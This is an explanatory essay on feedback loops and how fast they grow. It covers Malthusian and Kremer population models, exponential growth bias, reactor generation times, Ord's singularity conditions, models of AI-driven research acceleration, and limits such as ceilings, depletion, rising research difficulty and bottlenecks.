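The link from technology to people comes from Thomas Malthus. Land is limited, so income per head falls as population grows, and population adjusts until income is back at the level at which births just balance deaths. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, describe the result that this theory implies for the world before industry: better technology eventually led to a larger population but not a significantly richer one. If land accounts for a third of output, technology that is 1% better supports about 3% more people. In general, with a land share of s, population grows 1/s times as fast as technology:

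(dp/dt)/p = gp/s

Multiplying both sides by p gives dp/dt = (g/s)p². The growth exponent is 2, as in the 1960 fit.

Kremer tested this on population estimates that go back a million years. Growth averaged less than 0.00073% a year from 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC, 0.037% from then to the year 1, and 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600. In a regression over 37 periods, each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more growth a year, and the fitted line gave nearly zero growth at zero population, as the model requires. When he left the exponent free, his estimates of r ranged from about 1.9 to 2.4. The oldest population figures are educated guesses from archaeology, but the pattern also appeared in the data after 200 BC alone and in three other sets of estimates.

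This kind of correlation doesn't show that population drove technology, because technology might have accelerated by itself and driven population growth. Kremer calculated that, if so, technology's growth rate would have had to increase eightfold each time technology doubled. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate didn't increase by anything close to that.

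He also compared the Old World with the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which rising seas had cut off from it around 10,000 BC, at the end of the last ice age. If larger populations invent more, the larger regions should have developed more advanced technology. By 1500, the Old World did have the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania, which is also their order by land area. The last inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island, which the sea had also cut off, had died out thousands of years earlier.

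The four inhabited regions would fall in this order by chance one time in 24. That is suggestive, but the regions differed in climate, crops and animals as well as in size. The model also matches the order better than the numbers. It reproduces the Old World's population density in 1500 only if the effect of population on growth is about six times as strong as in the regression, and even then it predicts far too few people in the Americas.

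### How the hyperbola failed

In Kremer's data, world population growth peaked in the 1960s, at 2.0% a year. The table compares his figures with the values the 1960 formula implies.

| Decade | Actual growth per year | Formula's growth per year | Actual population at end | Formula's population at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 1.8% | 1.4% | 3.0 billion | 2.8 billion |
| 1960s | 2.0% | 1.6% | 3.7 billion | 3.3 billion |
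| 1970s | 1.9% | 1.9% | 4.5 billion | 4.0 billion |
| 1980s | 1.8% | 2.4% | 5.3 billion | 5.0 billion |

The loop had stopped accelerating by the 1970s, but population totals alone still made the formula look too cautious. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of the formula's prediction in 1994, halfway between the formula's publication and its predicted doomsday. Population had built up a lead while growth was unusually fast, and the slower growth took decades to erase it.

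After that the gap widened quickly. Crist (2022) puts the world's population at 7.9 billion, with 10 to 11 billion expected by the end of the century. The formula gives about 40 billion for 2022. Making its date 5.5 years later, the full stated error, would still give about 18 billion. In early October 2026, five weeks before that date, the formula gives about 1.7 trillion.

The arrival of 13 November therefore adds little to what the growth rate made clear half a century ago. It is still a reminder that a hyperbola can fit nineteen centuries of data and then fail, because the fit cannot show that the feedback loop will keep working under conditions it has not yet produced.

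Kremer's fuller model offers a reason for the break. People can only have children so fast, so once technology improves faster than population can follow, income per head rises. In this model, people have fewer children above a certain income, so better technology no longer speeds up population growth, and the feedback loop weakens. Kremer observes that his equations would otherwise have produced an infinite population in finite time, as the 1960 formula did.

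### How people judge exponential growth

A fitted hyperbola can greatly overestimate future growth, but people who extrapolate by eye usually underestimate it, an error psychologists call exponential growth bias. In the experiment that established the bias, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) showed people several successive values of a rapidly growing quantity and asked them to predict a later one. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90% of the participants predicted less than half the correct value, and two thirds predicted less than a tenth.

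A later experiment shows that the size of the error depends partly on which answer is counted as correct. Wagenaar and Timmers, in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, gave 128 psychology students series such as 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, in which each number is about 2.7 times the one before. The students had 20 seconds to say what value the process would reach if it continued for as many years again. Some saw three numbers from the same curve (3, 20, 148), and others saw seven.

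The exponential curve through these numbers reaches about 8,100, while the line that Wagenaar and Timmers fitted to the answers of students who saw five numbers gives roughly 440. But five numbers don't prove that a process is exponential. The simplest polynomial through the same five points, a curve built from powers of time, reaches only about 2,600, and a student who assumed that curve would not have misunderstood the numbers. A polynomial accounts quite well for the answers of students who saw only three numbers, but not for those of students who saw five or seven, which were far lower than the polynomial's values.

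Students who saw seven numbers gave worse estimates than those who saw three, with answers only about a third as large. Wagenaar and Timmers had expected this, on the theory that people look at the first few differences between neighbouring values, which are smaller when the points lie closer together. The earlier experiments had suggested that people do multiply at each step, but by much too small a factor. They would extend a series that grows 2.7-fold per step at little more than 1.2-fold.

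Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that participants misjudged exponential series considerably less when the numbers decreased. With decreasing series, about a quarter of those who worked with numbers met the statistical standard.

In *On getting it right by being wrong*, Hamann (2022) treats the 1975 experiment as flawed research that scientists cited more and more during the COVID-19 pandemic. But there is other evidence for the bias. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend linear and exponential trends in scatterplots. People extended the linear trends accurately and with little bias, so the difficulty is specific to curves that keep bending upwards.

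The bias also affects judgements about real quantities, even when people are estimating recent growth rather than forecasting. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers and colleagues (2020) asked Americans to estimate the number of coronavirus cases on each of the five days from 17 to 21 March 2020. On average, the estimates rose almost in a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they understated the growth over the period by 45.7%.

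People also underestimate slower exponential growth if it lasts long enough. In *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011), most participants expected savings to grow in a straight line over 40 years. At 5% interest, $1,000 becomes about $7,000 in that time. Someone who adds the first year's $50 of interest 40 times arrives at $3,000.

Knowing about the bias does little to prevent it. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* describes an experiment in which more than 80% of the participants who estimated case numbers expected other people to underestimate them, and then made the same mistake themselves. Stating growth as a doubling time instead of a percentage rate did reduce the bias. Someone who hears that cases double every three days can count ten doublings in a month and arrive at a thousandfold increase, which is not easy to work out from the equivalent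 rate of 26% a day.

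## How long one trip round the loop takes

The doubling time of a loop depends on its gain and on its generation time, which is the time one trip round the loop takes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* compares a loop that doubles its input in one second with a loop that quadruples its input in two. Both have a doubling time of one second, but their generation times are one second and two seconds. If g is the loop gain, then

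doubling time = generation time × ln 2/ln g

The two loops look identical when measured every two seconds, but after one second the first has doubled its input and the second has not yet produced anything.

The howl of microphone feedback also grows louder in steps. If the microphone is 30 metres from the loudspeaker, sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the volume steps up about every tenth of a second, as Ord points out. At a loop gain of 1.1, the sound takes just over seven trips to double, or about two thirds of a second. If the microphone is moved to 3 metres and the amplifier is turned down to keep the gain at 1.1, the sound doubles ten times as fast. The generation time affects how quickly a howl builds up, but not whether it starts.

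### Neutrons in a reactor

When a uranium-235 nucleus splits, it releases 2.4 neutrons on average, and each of them may split another nucleus. Many don't, because other materials absorb them or they leave the fuel. The multiplication factor k is the average number of neutrons from each fission that go on to cause another, so it is the loop gain of the chain reaction. Operators adjust k with control rods, which contain neutron absorbers such as boron or cadmium. When k is 1, the power stays constant.

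More than 99% of the neutrons are prompt, meaning they emerge at the moment of fission. In an example from Nave's *Control Rods for Fission Reactors*, a prompt neutron takes about a thousandth of a second to cause the next fission. The other 0.65% are delayed neutrons, which the fragments of the split nucleus release 14 seconds later on average.

Suppose k is 1.001. The reaction then needs 693 generations to double. If all neutrons were prompt, this would take 0.693 seconds. With the delayed neutrons included, the average generation time is

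0.9935 × 0.001 + 0.0065 × 14 = 0.092 seconds

and 693 generations take about 64 seconds. The gain is the same in both cases, but the reaction doubles in less than a second in one and in about a minute in the other.

The extra time allows mechanical controls to work. In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, safety devices shut down the reactor within 9 seconds of the triggering event, according to Nave. At a k of 1.001, a reaction would grow about 8,000-fold in that time with only prompt neutrons, but by about 10% with delayed neutrons. Routine changes can be slower. *CANDU Fundamentals* (2004), a training text on a Canadian type of reactor, gives an example in which k is 1.0005 and the power takes 100 seconds to rise from 60% to 99%.

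The delayed neutrons, though few, largely determine the average generation time. *Reactor Theory (Neutron Characteristics)*, part of a US Department of Energy handbook, uses a prompt generation time of 0.00005 seconds, a twentieth of Nave's figure. Using that value in Nave's calculation shortens the average by only about 1%.

This protection disappears if k rises too far. At a k of 1.001, the prompt neutrons alone have a gain of 0.9945 (1.001 × 0.9935). They cannot sustain the reaction, so the delayed neutrons limit how fast it grows. At a k of about 1.0065, the prompt neutrons reach a gain of 1, and the reactor is "prompt critical". At 1.01, their gain is 1.0034, and the reaction doubles in about a fifth of a second. Using the average generation time would give more than 6 seconds, but that average works only while the prompt neutrons need the delayed ones to sustain the reaction.

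The margin varies with the fuel. *Nuclear Reactor Theory IV*, lecture notes from Brigham Young University, gives a delayed-neutron share of only about 0.2% for plutonium-239. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency, operators of TRIGA research reactors deliberately go past the prompt-critical point to produce pulses of power, but these reactors use specially designed fuel.

### Why growth in steps stays finite

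The equation dA/dt = kA^r assumes that every gain immediately contributes to further growth. If a gain first has to go round a loop, the level changes from one trip to the next:

A(n+1) = A(n) + f(A(n))

A(n) is the level after n trips, and f(A) is the amount a trip adds when the level is A. Suppose f(A) = A² and A starts at 1. In the continuous version, where dA/dt = A², the level becomes infinite at time 1. The table shows what happens if each trip takes one unit of time instead.

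| Trips completed | Level | Doubling time during the latest trip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | |
| 1 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 42 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 1,806 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 3,263,442 | 0.09 |

After ten trips the level has more than 200 digits, but it is still finite. With a fixed generation time, only finitely many trips fit in before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. Ord concludes that such a loop cannot become singular, meaning infinite by some date, however large the growth per trip. The same holds if trips vary in length but never take less than some minimum time.

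The doubling time in the table is an average over a trip that still takes one full unit of time, so it can approach zero without growth being singular. This is why Ord focuses on generation time.

Savings accounts show why the steps are easy to overlook. At 100% interest, $1 becomes $2 in a year if the bank pays interest once, $2.59 if it pays ten times, and $2.72 if it pays continuously. If the yearly growth rate is instead the square of the current amount, f(A) = A², the same three schedules give 2, 6.1 and infinity. A continuous equation is therefore a fair approximation for exponential growth with short steps, but it can badly misrepresent growth that is faster than exponential.

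Research projects overlap, so technology usually improves more smoothly than a staircase. That doesn't remove the limit, because each improvement still takes time to affect later work. Ord represents this with a delay:

dA/dt = f(A(t − T))

The speed of growth now depends on A's level T years earlier. That earlier level is finite throughout any period of length T, so A grows at a finite speed and is still finite at the end of the period.

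### When the trips get shorter

Singular growth becomes possible again if each trip can take less time than the one before. Let T(n) be the duration of the nth trip. Ord's singularity theorem says that growth in steps is singular if it meets two conditions, and only then:

T(1) + T(2) + T(3) + … is finite

the gains from all trips add up to infinity

He calls the first the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose runner must cover infinitely many shrinking distances. Trips of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on meet it because together they take one year, but trips of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on do not, because their total eventually passes any limit. The second, the boundlessness condition, is much easier to meet. Adding 1 on every trip is enough, and so is adding 1/n on the nth trip.

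A loop that fails one condition cannot become singular, however easily it meets the other. Ord illustrates this with two extreme loops. In the first, the nth trip takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. This loop never becomes singular because it fails the Zeno condition. In the second, the nth trip takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. This loop does become singular because it meets both conditions.

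Whether a loop has a singularity can matter little in practice. Of these two loops, the one without a singularity grows far more over the first century. If both start at 1, the first loop, which has no singularity, passes 600 digits in just over two years, while the second has only reached 3. The second reaches about 70 after 50 years and about 500 after 100 years, then becomes infinite within the next seven months.

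### Computers that design faster computers

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, described a loop whose trips get shorter. In Ord's simplified version, computing speed doubles every two years, and AI systems take over the research that makes this happen. When computing speed doubles, these researchers also work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

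2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4

Each doubling takes half the remaining time, so infinitely many fit into four years. If speed starts at 1, it equals 4/(4 − t) at the end of each doubling, where t is the time in years. This is the same type of curve as the 1960 population formula, with a growth exponent of 2.

The original model is more detailed. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, started from the point at which machines with human-level ability in science are available, and used two equations:

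dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = 0.173c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, including machines, with the human community counted as 1. x is the computing power that a dollar buys, which also starts at 1, and R is the yearly spending on machines. In the first equation, spending adds machines to the community, and adds more of them when computing is cheaper. In the second, a larger community makes the price of computing fall faster. The constant 0.173 makes x double every four years if the community stays at its original size.

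In this model, c becomes infinite for any positive amount of spending. Solomonoff calculated that this would take 4.62 years if a year's spending could buy machines equal to the whole human community at the starting price. It would take 11.11 years with a tenth of that spending and 21.51 years with a hundredth, so cutting spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long. He warned that such infinities usually mean the equations have stopped being valid, but he thought it very likely that the community could grow at least a hundredfold in the 11-year case.

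The cycles can take a finite total time even if speed doesn't double on each one. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Moravec (1999) compared several relationships between knowledge and computer speed, assuming that computers produce the knowledge. Growth is exponential if speed rises in proportion to knowledge, but it reaches infinity in a finite time if speed rises with the square of knowledge.

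The same contrast appears if we count generations of machines and assume the first cycle takes two years. When the nth generation is n times as fast as the first, the cycles take 2, 1, 2/3 and 1/2 years, and so on. A thousand cycles take 15 years and a million take 29, and the total grows without limit. When the nth generation is n² times as fast, the cycles take 2, 1/2, 2/9 and 1/8 years, and so on, and the total never exceeds about 3.3 years.

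Moravec was surprised that the boundary lay in this range, where he had expected tame behaviour. In a later note, *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), he found that the boundary lies very close to the proportional case, in the same narrow zone around A ln A that Ord later described.

All these models assume that faster computers shorten the whole cycle. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines giving the engineers at the chip maker Intel much slower or much faster computers. Chips then doubled in performance every 18 months. He guesses that doubling would take about 19 months with the slower computers and 17 with the faster ones, because computing speed is not what limits the engineers. If he is right, calculation takes up only about a month of the cycle, and even infinitely fast computers would shorten it only to about 17 months.

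In Solomonoff's case, the machines also do the engineers' thinking, so a larger part of the cycle would speed up, but factories would still need time to make the chips.

### A floor under the cycle time

Suppose every cycle in Ord's version of the model must take at least three months. The table compares the dates on which each doubling ends.

| Doublings completed | Speed | Year, without a floor | Year, with a three-month floor |
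|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.875 | 4 |
| 6 | 64 | 3.938 | 4.25 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3.996 | 5.25 |

The two columns are identical up to the fourth doubling. After that, every cycle in the last column takes three months and doubles the speed, so speed grows exponentially, by a factor of 16 a year. Lowering the floor to six weeks would raise that factor to 256. If each cycle instead added a fixed amount, growth would become linear. If the multiple kept rising from cycle to cycle, growth would remain faster than exponential, but speed would not become infinite in a finite time.

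Ord considers a floor very likely in AI research, and he sketches four phases that could follow if each cycle multiplies capability by a constant:

- Phase 0: people do all the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
- Phase 1: AI systems do more and more of the work, and the generation time falls towards machine speed. The percentage growth rate rises, so growth is super-exponential.
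- Phase 2: AI systems do all the work, and the generation time has reached its floor. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than in phase 0.
- Phase 3: capability approaches a ceiling, and growth slows down.

During phase 1, the data may show little sign that phase 2 is coming. Suppose each cycle doubles capability, the first takes a year, each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, and none can take less than a month. Someone who extended the pattern of the first nine years would predict infinite capability at year 10. In fact, the cycles reach the one-month floor after 9.2 years, and from then on capability doubles every month, which is still about 4,000-fold growth a year.

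### When more research effort stops helping

A delay also limits what a laboratory can gain by adding staff and computers. Burtsev models an AI research system in which an improvement affects further research only after a delay τ. In his model, R is the factor by which feedback outweighs the increasing difficulty of research, so small improvements reinforce themselves when R is above 1. The yearly growth rate λ of a small extra improvement satisfies

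λ + vσ = vσR × e^(−λτ)

where v is the pace of research and σ measures how quickly research gets harder. Dividing by vσ turns the left side into 1 + λ/(vσ). As v increases, the second term shrinks towards zero, which leaves 1 = R × e^(−λτ), or

λ = ln R/τ

This is the highest rate that any amount of research effort can reach. At that rate, an improvement grows by a factor of R in each delay period.

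Burtsev uses a delay of half a year in his main scenarios. If R is 2, a small improvement can at most double every half-year, or quadruple every year. The table starts from a pace at which vσ is 1 per year.

| Pace of research | Growth of a small improvement in one year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7-fold |
| 10 | 3.2-fold |
| 100 | 3.9-fold |
| no limit | 4-fold |

The first tenfold increase in pace makes a large difference, but the second adds little. Halving the delay to three months, by contrast, would raise the limit on growth from fourfold to 16-fold a year.

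The limit applies to small improvements while R stays the same, not to total capability, which also rises through ordinary research. Burtsev chose the half-year as a plausible value and did not measure it. He also notes that more computing power can shorten the development cycle. A laboratory would raise the limit if it used its new computers to train each model faster, but would only move closer to it by running more projects at once.

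### Cycles that last seconds

One objection to all these limits is that some AI improvement cycles are already extremely short. Ord himself describes a wide range. Developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips, takes decades. Improving pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model, takes months. An AI system can redesign its scaffold, the software that supplies it with tools and instructions, in seconds. If cycles this short can drive progress, a minimum cycle time of a few seconds would hardly matter.

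Ord replies that the short cycles cover only a tiny part of what makes AI systems better at AI research. A system that keeps rewriting its own scaffold may improve at first, but the model inside it stays the same, so he expects the gains to run out quickly. Further progress would then have to come from the slower cycles. Those could get shorter too, but he thinks each would eventually reach a minimum length.

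The reactor example supports part of this reply. Prompt neutrons complete their loop thousands of times faster than delayed ones, but at a k of 1.001 they cannot sustain growth alone, so the delayed neutrons determine how fast the reaction grows. At a k of 1.01 the prompt neutrons can sustain growth alone, and the delayed neutrons no longer slow it. A short cycle in AI research would likewise determine the speed of growth only if its own gain stayed above 1 while everything else remained unchanged. Ord thinks its gain would not stay above 1, which is plausible for scaffolds, but he presents this as a judgement and gives no measurements.

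He suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the reinforcement learning that follows, in which a model practises tasks whose answers a computer can check. To settle the objection, the companies would also have to measure how much each shorter cycle adds and how soon its gains run out.

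## What weakens or ends a loop

A minimum cycle time limits how fast a loop can grow but not how far. Five other mechanisms can slow or stop a loop, and any of them could affect the machine shop that keeps its output. The shop may reach a ceiling because its floor has room for only 1,000 machines. It may exhaust its fuel if it casts its machines from a pile of scrap iron that nobody replenishes. It may face rising difficulty, with each design improvement taking more engineering work than the last. Operators, whom the shop cannot build, may run short and become a bottleneck. Or crowded machines may break down more often, creating a balancing loop that strengthens as the stock grows.

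### Ceilings and balancing loops

Suppose the shop can build new machines at 10% of its stock a year, but finds a place for only some of them. If half of the floor is free, it can place half of them, and if a tenth is free, a tenth. With K as the number of machines the floor can hold,

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K) = kA − kA²/K

This is the logistic equation, which Ord describes as exponential growth with an extra term that starts very small. The extra term hardly matters while A is far below K, but when A reaches K, the two terms cancel and growth stops.

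The equation is easiest to solve using the ratio of occupied to free floor space, A/(K − A), which grows exponentially at rate k. The table starts with 100 machines, room for 1,000, and k = 0.1 per year.

| Years elapsed | Machines without a ceiling | Machines with a ceiling | Added per year | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 9.0 | 9.0% |
| 10 | 272 | 232 | 17.8 | 7.7% |
| 20 | 739 | 451 | 24.8 | 5.5% |
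| 30 | 2,009 | 691 | 21.4 | 3.1% |
| 40 | 5,460 | 858 | 12.1 | 1.4% |
| 60 | 40,343 | 978 | 2.1 | 0.2% |

The percentage growth rate falls from the start, but the number of machines added per year keeps rising until the floor is half full. This is because the slope of kA − kA²/K is k − 2kA/K, which is zero at A = K/2. In the example this happens in year 22, so an owner who watches only the yearly additions sees no slowdown until then.

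A higher ceiling adds little time. If the floor had room for 2,000 machines, it would be half full only about seven years later. But a ceiling that is already close can end a loop almost at once. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel, a low-level program that carries out calculations on a chip. If it runs at 50% efficiency, further work can at most double its speed.

A balancing loop can produce exactly the same curve. Suppose the shop has unlimited floor space, but crowding causes breakdowns, so that it loses 1% of its machines a year when it has 100, 2% when it has 200 and 10% when it has 1,000. At 1,000 machines, the losses cancel the 10% that the shop builds each year.

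When the owner doubles the building rate to 20%, the shop with limited space fills up sooner but still stops at 1,000 machines. The shop with breakdowns grows to 2,000, the size at which it loses 20% of its machines a year. A stronger amplifying loop therefore raises the level set by a balancing loop but does not move a fixed ceiling.

For losses to end growth, the loss per machine has to rise with the stock. If 4% of the machines wore out each year regardless of crowding, the shop would grow at 6% instead of 10% and never stop. If the losses are delayed, so that breakdowns depend on how crowded the shop was ten years earlier, the stock climbs past 1,000 before the losses catch up, and then falls back.

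### Exhausted fuel

In an epidemic, infected people infect others, and the loop needs people who can still catch the disease. The basic reproduction number, R₀, is the average number of people one infected person infects when everyone else is susceptible. As people recover and become immune, fewer of an infected person's contacts can catch the disease, so the loop gain falls to R₀ multiplied by the susceptible share of the population.

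If R₀ is 3, the gain falls to 1 when one third of the population is still susceptible. The immune share at that point, two thirds, is called the herd immunity threshold. Ashby and Best explain in *Herd immunity* that transmission generally cannot sustain itself once immunity exceeds this level. But new infections continue as the epidemic declines, and in the simplest epidemic model about 94% of the population eventually catches the disease.

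This is because the epidemic peaks at the threshold. The number of infected people stops rising at that point, when about 30% of the population is infected at once in this model. Each of them infects slightly fewer than one other person on average, and that average keeps falling. The chain of infections fades like the echoes in the lecture hall, but it starts from so many people that another 27% of the population catches the disease before it ends.

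Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental bound on epidemic overshoot in the SIR model*, call this last part the overshoot. To find it, they use an equation for the share S of people who never catch the disease:

S = e^(−R₀(1 − S))

One can read the equation as the probability that a person avoids infection by chance. If 94% of people are infected at some point and each of them makes three potentially infectious contacts, the average person receives 3 × 0.94, or 2.82, such contacts. If the contacts fall at random, the chance of receiving none is e^(−2.82), or about 6%, which matches the 6% who are never infected.

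A vaccination campaign that reached two thirds of the population before the first case would prevent the epidemic from growing. The threshold is the same, but hardly anyone is infected when the population reaches it. It therefore matters how fast a loop that runs on fuel is running when its gain drops below 1.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that the overshoot in this model is largest when R₀ is about 2.15, where it reaches 29.8% of the population. It is smaller at higher R₀. A more contagious disease infects more people in total, but it has already infected most of them by the time it peaks.

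The first wave of COVID-19 in Manaus, Brazil, where the virus spread with little to slow it, provides a test of the model. With an early reproduction number of about 2.3, the model predicts that infections peak when 57% of the population has been infected and that the final total reaches 86%. Estimates from antibody data are about 36% and 66%. The model gets the overshoot, the share of the population infected after the peak, roughly right (29% against 30%), but its figures for the peak and the final total are both about 20 percentage points too high. One possible reason is that people avoided contact as cases rose, which would add a balancing loop to the depletion of susceptible people.

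### Rising difficulty

A loop can also weaken because each step takes more work than the last. The best-known evidence comes from computer chips. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and it held for decades. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, asked how much research this took. They treated progress as the product of two quantities:

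growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity

The growth rate is measured as the percentage growth in transistors per chip, which stayed at about 35% a year from 1971 to 2014. The number of researchers is measured as the research spending of the main chip firms divided by the wages of college-educated workers, and it rose more than 18-fold. Since growth stayed the same, research productivity fell to about one eighteenth of its earlier level, halving roughly every ten years.

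Computers were helping to design chips during this time. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* points out that chip designers depend on demanding software, which runs better on better chips. The industry's output therefore fed back into its research, but progress did not speed up. Even with this help, the industry needed 18 times the effort to keep the same pace.

An equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, and that Ord discusses, shows what rising difficulty does to the curve:

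dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers, and δ is their basic productivity. λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If the number of researchers is constant, this becomes the standard growth equation with r = 1 − β, so the percentage growth rate falls whenever β is above 0.

The percentage growth rate stays constant only if λ times the growth rate of L equals β times the growth rate of A. In the chip industry, effort (L) grew by about 7% a year and transistor counts (A) by about 35%. Setting λ to 1, which ignores duplication, gives a β of about 0.2 and an r of about 0.8.

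If the industry had kept its research staff at the 1971 level, growth would have slowed from 35% a year to an estimated 9% by 2014, and the doubling time would have risen from two years to almost eight. By the same estimate, transistor counts would have risen about a thousandfold instead of more than a millionfold.

But growth would not have stopped. In this equation, rising difficulty makes each gain take longer but puts no level out of reach, so a slowdown caused by difficulty alone is not evidence of a ceiling. Even if β is 2, so that r is −1, another doubling always follows, though each takes four times as long as the one before.

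### Are ideas really getting harder to find?

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, object to how Bloom and colleagues count ideas. On the same data, research productivity fell 18-fold if each idea adds a fixed *percentage* of transistors, but rose about 64,000-fold if each idea adds a fixed *number*. The second figure is a rise because chips gained over a million times as many transistors per year in 2014 as in 1971.

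In a reply printed with Guzey and colleagues' essay, Bloom and his coauthors agree that ideas have no natural unit. They say that their subject is exponential growth, and that sustaining it takes more and more research. This answer seems sufficient for feedback loops. Changing the unit changes what "an idea" means, but not how much effort the industry put in or how fast transistor counts grew, so the estimate of r stays the same.

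The objections to the measure of effort are more serious, because they would change r. Bloom and colleagues' own narrower count, which leaves out the firms' research on other products, lowers the estimated increase in effort from 18-fold to 8-fold. Guzey and colleagues then suppose that half of the remaining research was about other uses of semiconductors, such as solar cells, which lowers it to 4-fold. If the most talented engineers also moved to software, so that the average chip researcher produced a quarter as many ideas, the increase disappears. They make these last two assumptions to show how fragile the estimate is, and think it implausible that effort stayed constant.

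Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that the average ability of researchers in the United States fell by about 49% between 1960 and 2017, mainly because many more people went to college. Part of their evidence is that researchers who left for other work had earned less than those who stayed, which suggests that people on the margin of the profession are less able than the average researcher.

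If the same decline applied to chip research, it would account for a factor of about two, leaving a 4-fold increase in the narrower count. Bloom and colleagues argue that dividing by wages already partly corrects for talent, since less able researchers earn less. Rising difficulty therefore seems real, but the figure of 18 probably overstates it. Ekerdt and Wu add that the dilution of talent is temporary, because average ability stops falling once research's share of the workforce stops growing. Separating this temporary effect from permanent difficulty nearly doubles the long-run growth rate that this type of model predicts.

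By contrast, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) finds, using 45 years of data, that American firms now obtain more patents for each unit of research input. Firms whose patents grow faster still tend to raise their productivity faster, but the growth that remains after accounting for patents has declined. If a patent represents as much progress as it did decades ago, the slowdown comes from somewhere other than research. But firms may be patenting smaller advances, and a patent count cannot rule that out.

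### Bottlenecks and growth spurts

Cunningham and colleagues describe a bottleneck with a formula for two processes that are both necessary. Suppose that making an AI system requires two kinds of computation whose costs add up. If A1 and A2 are the efficiencies of the two, then their costs are 1/A1 and 1/A2, and the overall efficiency A satisfies

1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

If A1 and A2 are both 1, each process uses 1 unit of resources, so the total is 2 and A is 0.5. Making the second process ten times as efficient cuts its use to 0.1, so the total is 1.1 and A is 0.91. Even if the second process used no resources, the first would still use 1 unit, so A would only reach 1. A 1% gain in A2 raises A by 0.5% at the start, but by only 0.09% after the tenfold gain.

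A loop that improves only one of the two processes can cause a temporary growth spurt. Suppose A1 stays at 1, while A2 starts at 0.1 and grows at a rate of 40% times A, because a more efficient system is more useful in research.

| Years elapsed | A2 | Growth of A2 per year | Overall A | Growth of A per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 3.6% | 0.09 | 3.3% |
| 24 | 0.5 | 13% | 0.33 | 8.9% |
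| 28 | 1 | 20% | 0.50 | 10% |
| 31 | 2 | 27% | 0.67 | 8.9% |
| 36 | 10 | 36% | 0.91 | 3.3% |
| 42 | 100 | 40% | 0.99 | 0.4% |

At first, nearly all of the cost lies in the second process, so almost every gain in A2 shows up in A. Overall growth triples in 28 years, and the loop looks explosive, with a growth exponent that starts at about 1.9. Once A2 overtakes A1, most of the cost lies in the process that the loop doesn't improve. Overall growth then falls back to its starting rate within eight years, even though A2 is growing faster than ever.

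Someone who tracked only A2 would therefore see steady acceleration and miss the stall. Cunningham and colleagues think such spurts are likely in AI, because AI systems will probably help more with some parts of the work than others. They expect the largest boosts where checking whether a change worked takes few resources, as in making finished models run more efficiently, and smaller boosts in designing new model architectures, where checking takes many.

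### How a loop can escape its limits

A limit on one method need not apply to the next. Computing machines used mechanical gears, then relays, vacuum tubes and transistors. Guzey and colleagues use these examples to argue that a study of one technology cannot show whether research as a whole is getting harder, since nobody knew in advance that the transistor would make the earlier devices obsolete. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* suggests that AI may progress through a series of S-shaped curves, with a new approach starting the next curve after each one flattens.

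Bloom and colleagues look at the whole American economy to see whether new technologies make up for the aging of old ones, and find that research productivity fell 41-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s. However, they measure progress by total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that more labour and capital do not explain. Guzey and colleagues point out that this measure fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. The measure also reflects recessions and how well an economy uses its resources, so it is a rough guide to whether new methods arrive fast enough.

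A new method may also only maintain the existing pace of progress. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* gives the example of extreme ultraviolet lithography, which helped continue Moore's law without accelerating it. *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"* describes growth as a balance between ideas getting harder to find and people getting better at finding them. It describes the slower growth of the past 50 years as an exception to a much longer history of acceleration.

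A second loop can also remove a bottleneck by supplying the scarce input. In the machine shop, the owner could spend part of the profits on training operators. More machines would then bring in more money to train operators, who could run still more machines. Cunningham and colleagues describe the same arrangement for AI companies, where better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips and data.

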